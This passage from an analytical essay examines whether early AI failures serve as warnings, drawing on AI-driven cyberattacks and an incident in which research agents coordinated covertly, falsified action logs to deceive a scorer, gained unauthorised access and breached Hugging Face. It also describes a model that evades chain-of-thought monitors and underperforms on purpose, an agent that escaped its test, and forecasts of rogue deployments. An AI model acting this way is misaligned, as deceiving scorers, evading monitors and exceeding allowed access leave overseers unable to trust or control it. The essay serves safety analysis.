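Breaking in also doesn't guarantee that an attacker makes money. The South Korean gang demanded a total of 360 million won (about $271,000) from 38 organisations, but Cybernews' *High risk, no reward* reports that only one paid, and that it paid 300,000 won ($226). The asymmetry helps an attacker get access to data, but selling the data or extorting the victims depends on people, and an agent can't retry those steps thousands of times at no cost.

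Failures can also hurt attackers, because they attract attention. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that tools like ARTEX "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). These tools generate heavy traffic and touch almost everything they find. Amazon learned about the campaign to steal AI keys because the agents sent requests containing their own working memory to its decoy systems. This may not matter much to a thief who needs ten minutes in a database. But for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year, one noisy mistake can end the operation, so *L* is large and the spy's position is closer to the office worker's. This may be one reason a person kept steering Vapor Panda's agents, while the thieves in Check Point's study mostly asked for progress updates.

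### Whether cheap systems came first

Stronger systems had these capabilities before cheap ones did. In April 2026, more than three months before ARTEX was available to download, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models of the time, completed a UK AI Security Institute test that simulates an attack on a company network. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face about two weeks before ARTEX came out.

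It is harder to say whether they were the first to cause widespread harm, because earlier attackers had already done a lot of damage with other models. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and gained access to 400 million records. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) reports that the attacker used Claude Code for the intrusions and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported that another attacker had compromised over 600 network security devices in more than 55 countries, using commercial AI services in what AWS compared to an assembly line for cybercrime.

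| Period | Attack or test | Models | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed November 2025 | GTG-1002 | Claude | About 30 targets, few breached |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Mexican agencies | Claude, GPT-4.1 | 9 agencies, 400 million records |
| Reported February 2026 | Network security devices | Several commercial services | Over 600 devices |
| April 2026 | AI Security Institute's simulated attack | Claude Mythos Preview | No victims |
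| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Mostly an internal OpenAI model | One company |
| From August 2026 | Attacks with ARTEX | Mostly DeepSeek, where known | Hundreds of organisations |

The Mexican case came first by number of records, with about 6,000 times as many as the theft from the South Korean financial firms. The attack on network devices came first by geographical spread. Neither clearly involved a frontier model, since GPT-4.1 was already old by then and "commercial services" can include cheap models. But the two cases rule out the simple claim that cheap models in attack scaffolds did the first widespread damage.

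ARTEX probably does come first by number of separate attackers. The earlier cases each involved one person or group, but within four months of ARTEX's release, thieves, extortion gangs and several states' spies were all using the scaffold. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Some of the increase may be due to CrowdStrike getting better at recognising these attacks.

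Skilled attackers used leading models first, and about a year later a cheap model in a free scaffold could do similar work for many more people. Cheap systems may simply follow the frontier and spread its abilities, which would explain this order more simply than the argument does. The argument's premise still explains part of what happened, because most criminals could not get access to the strongest systems. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and Opus 5.5's guardrails drove at least one attacker away. If the best models had been unguarded, attackers with enough money or stolen keys would probably have used those instead.

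### Misuse and loss of control

People directed all of these campaigns. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that in the attacks CrowdStrike and the security company Kaspersky described, a person chose the targets and goals, and the model chose the commands. Rohit Nambiar, an analyst at Google, told iTnews that there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. A critic can fairly conclude that ARTEX shows criminals misusing a tool and provides no evidence about AI systems escaping human control.

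The objection is right about loss of control, but it doesn't affect the third premise, which concerns the systems people build and the access those systems get. It does limit what the premise can support, because a system is far from fully dangerous, however much data it steals, if a person supplies the harmful aim, picks the targets and can switch the agents off.

The line between misuse and loss of control is less clear in a few cases. In the cryptocurrency campaign, an agent found a way into the system that distributed a company's iPhone apps and decided on its own to alter a file there, which could have let the attacker reach the company's customers. The operator had asked for money but had never mentioned this kind of attack. The agent was still serving the operator's goal, so this wasn't a loss of control from the operator's point of view, but no person had chosen that victim or that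 method.

In the campaign to steal AI keys, the agents obtained the means to keep running, as a self-sustaining system would need to do. But people had designed the campaign that way, giving the agents a fixed sequence of countries to work through and telling them which kinds of site to prefer.

The clearest exception was an accident. In early November, WorkOS, which makes software for developers, confirmed that an ARTEX agent had breached one of its internal sales applications and taken customer data. A security researcher had been running the agent in a supposedly isolated test, and it got out. WorkOS called the contact unintended, and the researcher deleted the data. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, had warned that ARTEX doesn't technically enforce the limits an operator sets on its targets, so whether an agent respects them depends on the configuration and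 the model. One accident doesn't show how often this happens, but lawful users of ARTEX rely on the same limits.

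## What early failures can show about later systems

The fourth premise of the argument is that people notice when systems built on less capable models fail. Some writers in 2023 also hoped that such failures would serve as warning shots, serious enough to show a danger but not so serious as to prevent a response.

A useful warning shot has to meet three conditions: people notice it, they understand what caused it, and its lesson carries over to stronger systems. The chance that a given failure meets all three is

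P(noticed) × P(understood, if noticed) × P(carries over, if understood)

If the three chances were 80%, 50% and 50%, to use made-up numbers, only one failure in five would be useful. The premise covers only the first of these chances.

### Reasoning that people can read

A language model produces text one token at a time, and researchers call the computation behind each token a forward pass. A model that can't work out a plan within one pass has to write down intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought. A monitor, usually another model, can search those steps for signs of cheating or deception. Weaker models can do less in a single pass, so they depend more on their chain of thought. They are probably also worse at keeping a false story consistent over a long task.

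The Hugging Face agents ran on strong models, but their reasoning was still revealing. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions, so many of them looked for ways to falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in doing this. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The agents planned this openly in their written reasoning and didn't seem interested in disguising it. The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, although there may have been subtler ones.

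These agents tried to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide their behavior from human investigators. Their poor concealment may reflect that lack of effort rather than a lack of ability, so it is much less reassuring than if they had tried to deceive people and failed.

Readable reasoning also helps only if somebody reads it. Before the attack, OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, and paid less attention to models in research tests. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

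Failures of weaker systems can go unnoticed too. The developer whose coding agent chose an overpriced database found out from a bill six months later.

### A model that is harder to monitor

On 3 September, eight days after the reports on the attack, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The trade news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its reasoning, up from 16.1% for Sol.

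OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the model can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes the decline in monitorability as "a substantial decrease" and reports lower scores than Sol's at most output lengths. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that described readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile way to oversee agents.

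Part of the concern is that Astra reportedly uses a looped design. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model passes it through the same layers several times before writing the next token. If a model has *L* layers and repeats them *r* times, it does *L* × *r* layers of work between one written token and the next. With 100 layers and four repeats, for example, a plan that needs 300 steps could fit between two written tokens, and a monitor that reads only the text could not detect it.

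Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely not work for the purpose companies now use it for.

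How easily people notice failures depends on a model's design and training as well as its capability. Today's cheap models may keep reasoning in readable text for some time. But cheap models tend to follow the designs of frontier models, and their developers will have a reason to adopt looped designs if those save money.

### Five signs before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to understand what its agents were doing before they reached Hugging Face. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol was another, less direct sign.

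| Date (2026) | Sign | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training asked each other for missing files by leaving notes on a shared software service | The notes grew into a message board |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the service through June |
| June | METR reported the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested | METR treated it mainly as a problem for measuring ability, and found its visibility somewhat reassuring |
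| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff traced this to an ExploitGym test and advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The service failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known holes and restarted the tests on 7 July |

The response to the June alert is the easiest to understand. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so network probing could look like part of the test, and an alarm about an attack was of little use to staff. But the staff also learned that the agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network, neither of which was part of the test. The Hungarian news site Qubit calls this one of the most important turning points, because continuing was still a purely human decision.

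In July, OpenAI treated the problem as a security flaw, which was correct but incomplete. Its staff repaired the service and reported the weakness to the company that makes it, but they didn't address the agents' habit of looking for weaknesses whenever a task was impossible. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

Different people also knew different parts of what had happened. An internal team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff learned of it in June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see why the messages mattered. They were much like an agent that receives only one piece of a harmful job. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

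METR's finding was harder to act on. It showed that Sol would break a test's rules to get a better score, and the same motive was behind much of what happened in July. But METR had tested agents that could not communicate with each other, so its results did not suggest that more than a thousand of them would cooperate. In a later forum discussion, one commenter described the report as the incident in miniature. Another replied that this was easy to say afterwards and that they knew of only one person who had predicted anything like it.

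### What the investigators could find out

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, believed this too, but she later learned that most of the attackers could already produce the answers and were trying to find out how the scorer worked. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had got badly wrong, including the number of agents, how much they communicated, and how readily they sacrificed their own chances for the group.

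The agents' motive remains disputed, and OpenAI's technical report still says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The motive matters for deciding what to fix, because better protection for answer keys would help a lot if the agents were trying to get answers, but much less if they were trying to deceive whatever was judging them.

The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out most of the early signs. It didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although the investigators say that none of the undisclosed removals mattered to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and reviewing the transcripts took about $400,000 worth of AI processing.

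According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's remedies address the causes. METR says this could take weeks or months. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* went further and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get, with a law to require it if companies refuse.

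Later investigations may be harder. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thinks that will probably change with future models.

### Whether evidence from current models carries over

A 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong argued that current AIs provide almost no data relevant to aligning AGI. Its main point was that whatever a current language model does in a single forward pass may lack the central features of how an AGI would think, so people can't assume that the limits of today's models will apply to AGI. If a chatbot never plots against its users, for example, that may only be because it is unable to plot.

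In the longest reply, a commenter argued that powerful agents might not need strong forward passes. An agent could plan very well by reasoning in text, even if the underlying model could do almost no planning in a single pass. People could then read its important thoughts, and the main worries about hidden scheming would not apply, provided the model didn't conceal messages in its text. The commenter estimated a chance of around 15% that AI could automate research while still being this limited in a single pass. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher, and later cited OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length in text, as strong evidence.

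A third commenter liked the idea but doubted it would last. Training might reward models for concealing their thoughts, and developers were already working on designs that did not have to pass everything through text. The commenter guessed that those designs would arrive around the same time as AGI.

The evidence so far partly supports both sides. The agents of July 2026 were more capable than anything available in 2023, and they wrote out an enormous amount of planning, including plans to deceive their scorer. OpenAI's finding that Astra's evasion may mostly be limited to tasks with little reasoning also fits the reply. But Astra's reported design moves in the direction the third commenter expected, and it came while OpenAI was publicly committed to readable reasoning.

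The essay's argument is also weaker when applied to failures of a system than to failures of a model, because it concerns how an AI thinks. Two agents that can write to the same folder can exchange messages through it whether they reason in text or in hidden computation. The essay allows that models in scaffolds might be an exception, and that current training methods provide some data about how rewards shape behaviour.

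### Which failures will last

Agents having more access than they need is likely to remain a problem, because people decide what an agent can reach. Improving the model doesn't reduce the agent's permissions, and its owner will probably grant it more.

Shared channels should also remain a problem, because agents that do similar work usually share some software, storage or network. More capable agents will find channels that weaker ones would miss. After OpenAI erased the first board and blocked several routes, agents put their messages in folder names instead of in files. Wijk and colleagues found other channels, some outside OpenAI's systems.

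The problem of rewarding persistence in training could get worse as models improve. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to make a social media post show a particular update time, but gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. A weaker model would probably have failed and earned nothing. More capable models succeed at more workarounds, so the same faulty task teaches them more bad behaviour. In one of the training runs for the main model in the attack, this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

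Other failures should become rarer. Models that understand their tools better will choose the wrong one less often, and models that handle long prompts better will lose fewer instructions. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to fix both problems, since they make products worse. However, a better model still can't follow an instruction that the scaffold leaves out of its prompt. The warning was missing from Ash's prompt when it accepted a false owner in a new channel, and failures of that kind may persist.

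Clumsy concealment is among the failures that should become rarer as systems become more capable, which is a problem for premise 4. Weak systems' failures are easy to notice because they are clumsy, but people can learn the least about stronger systems from the clumsiest ones. The most useful early failures would be easy to notice and have causes that persist in stronger systems. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well, although it came from models at or near the frontier.

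### Fixes and false confidence

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack on 25 July. It then restricted network access across its research systems and extended its monitoring of reasoning and actions to training runs and tests. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Models must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools.

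Two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, have said their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The article also reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

Most of OpenAI's changes address lasting causes, such as access and shared services, so they should also help with stronger models. The monitoring is less certain to help, because part of it depends on the model's reasoning being readable. OpenAI says the results for Astra show the need for ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.

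A small failure that people can fix quickly may also make them too confident. OpenAI repaired its software service and restarted the tests within three days of the outage, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days after that. The repair closed only one route out of the test environment, but it made the environment look safe again.

Falling numbers of detected failures can mislead people in the same way. If *f* is the true number of violations and *d* is the share that monitors catch, the number of reports is

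*f* × *d*

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or it may have misbehaved just as often while the monitors caught half as much. OpenAI itself says that Astra reveals less in its reasoning. The first explanation is probably closer to the truth, because monitors can also see a model's actions, and OpenAI reports that Astra took fewer destructive actions in realistic tests. But we can't tell from the flags alone which explanation is right, and that will be harder to tell if later models reveal even less.

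The same difficulty arises if developers train models against their own monitors, as it did when the self-improving coding agent removed the markers its detector looked for.

### How much time is left

Christiano expected in 2023 that people would put more work into studying failures as AI systems became riskier, and to some extent they have. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of runs, and it gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. If this continues, each serious failure should leave people better prepared for the next one.

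Cotra is much less hopeful. She wrote in August that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to AI taking over. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge or control. These agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. If companies and governments handed more and more work to them, the agents might eventually gain control. The six-month forecast covers only the ability to set up a rogue deployment, and it is still open because it runs until about the end of February 2027.

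She doubts that people will get such a clear warning again, because later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could hide problems. In an earlier, starker version quoted by Mother Jones, she was unsure whether there would be "another warning shot before it's too late". She later changed this to "such a clear warning shot", which is easier to defend because smaller accidents have continued. In one that became public in November, the ARTEX agent escaped from a researcher's test and breached WorkOS.

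Some readers disagreed with her interpretation of the attack. One commenter suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it. This is plausible and fits what OpenAI found in training. But it is only partly reassuring, because an agent might also set up a rogue deployment if that helped with its task.

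In another forum thread, a commenter predicted that there would be so many warning shots that people would tire of them. Someone else objected that an incident counts as a warning shot only if people already understand the larger risk. Otherwise, governments may respond to an attack like the one on Hugging Face with rules about hacking and do nothing about loss of control.

Learning from a failure can take months. OpenAI's agents posted their first request for help on 12 May, and OpenAI and the outside investigators published their explanations on 26 August, about three and a half months later. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it grew about 1.8-fold in that time (2^(3.5/4)). Constant monitoring could remove most of the ten weeks that passed before OpenAI realised what its agents had done. The investigation took another five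 weeks, even though the company cooperated and the agents wrote down what they were thinking.
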